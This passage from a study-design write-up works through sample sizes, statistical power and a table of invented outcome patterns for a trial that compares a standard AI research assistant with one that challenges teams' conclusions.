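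A pilot with 20 teams per group would take 14,400 hours. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to about 60%, but only about a 30% chance of detecting the rise to 45%. An observed difference would have to be about 20 points to be statistically significant, so a pilot that detected a true difference of 15 points would overestimate it.

Stated confidence is easier to study than bad conclusions because every forecast gives a number instead of a yes or no. If confidence typically varies by 20 percentage points between forecasts, the same pilot could detect a difference of about 12 points in week seven's average confidence. Such a difference would show that the extra instructions affect people, but it wouldn't prove overconfidence.

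A pilot would be most useful for estimating the overall rate of bad conclusions, which 40 teams would be enough to estimate to within about ten percentage points. Planners' guesses can be far off. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to complete the core laboratory tasks, but both rates were below 7%, and they now suggest larger pilots. If the true rates in the twelve-week study were 10% and 15% instead of 30% and 45%, the organisers would need about 325 teams per group. They would then do better to choose harder questions or measure average confidence instead.

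### What the results would mean

A finding of no difference needs the most careful interpretation. If both groups of 76 teams had a rate of 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −10 to +10 percentage points. The organisers would need about 124 teams per group for an 80% chance of showing that one assistant is no more than ten points worse than the other, assuming the two are equally good. This estimate uses Rutterford and colleagues' formula for showing that two treatments are equivalent.

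The table compares the standard assistant with the challenging one, using invented figures.

| Pattern with the standard assistant | What the records would show | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Faster and as accurate | Teams close half their questions by week three, compared with week six. In week seven, both groups are 80% sure and 78% right. | The early conclusions weren't overconfident. The extra questioning cost three weeks and gained no accuracy, so a laboratory with similar questions should use the standard assistant, unless experts find that teams skipped cheap, useful tests. |
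| Faster and overconfident | Teams close half their questions by week three, compared with week six. In week seven they are 90% sure and 60% right, compared with 80% and 75%. | Teams settled too early, and the challenging assistant reduced the problem. Teams without AI might have done better or worse than either group. |
| Slower to reopen | The groups match until week seven. In week twelve, standard teams are still at least 80% sure of a wrong answer on 30% of all questions, compared with 15%. | The first conclusions were no worse, but teams held on to them for too long. A laboratory should make its assistant raise contrary evidence after a conclusion as well as before it. |
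| No difference | Speed, confidence and accuracy are about the same in both groups. | If both groups are well calibrated, there is little to fix. If both are 20 points too sure, the extra instructions failed, and only a no-AI group could show whether the assistant is to blame. |
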